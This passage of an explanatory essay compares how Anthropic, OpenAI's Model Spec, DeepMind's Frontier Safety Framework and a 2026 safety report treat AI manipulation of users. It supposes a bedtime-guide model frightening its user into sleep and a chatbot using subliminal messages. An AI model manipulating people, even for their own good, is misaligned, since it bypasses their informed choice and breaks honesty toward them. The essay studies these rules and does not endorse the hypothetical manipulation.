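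In another passage, Anthropic says that businesses building on Claude can't direct it to manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency or threats. The general rule also bars Claude itself from manipulating users for their own good, which the phrase "against their interests" might seem to permit if read alone. Anthropic does want Claude to care about people's long-term well-being, but that aim doesn't replace the requirement to use honest methods.

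OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, put more weight on whose aim a model was serving. The February 2025 version barred models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and it listed psychological manipulation and concealing relevant facts as ways of steering. If a model frightens the guide's user into going to bed, a goal she chose herself, it isn't clear that the model is pursuing an agenda of its own.

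Such a model could still break the Model Spec's separate rule against misleading users. In the 2025 version, a user could explicitly override the rule against lying but a developer couldn't, so the exception depended on the user's permission rather than on whether lying would benefit her. If the user had told the model, "Say whatever gets me to bed," she would have changed what it was allowed to do. The company behind the guide could not have done so by writing the same words into its instructions, however much it wanted her to sleep.

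Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework deals with a much larger danger. Its September 2025 version sets thresholds at which a model's abilities call for extra precautions, rather than rules for how a model should treat users. A model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The threshold depends on capability and harm, so a developer's good intentions don't keep a model below it. The guide's messages about bedtime would be far too minor to count.

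A company that uses such a threshold has to measure how much manipulation a model is capable of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes disagreement over how to identify harmful manipulation. A test that records only how much a model changes people's beliefs can't resolve this, because a sound argument may change them as much as a trick does. If the test also required harm, it would exclude most sound arguments, but it would also exclude the smoking chatbot, whose subliminal messages make people healthier.
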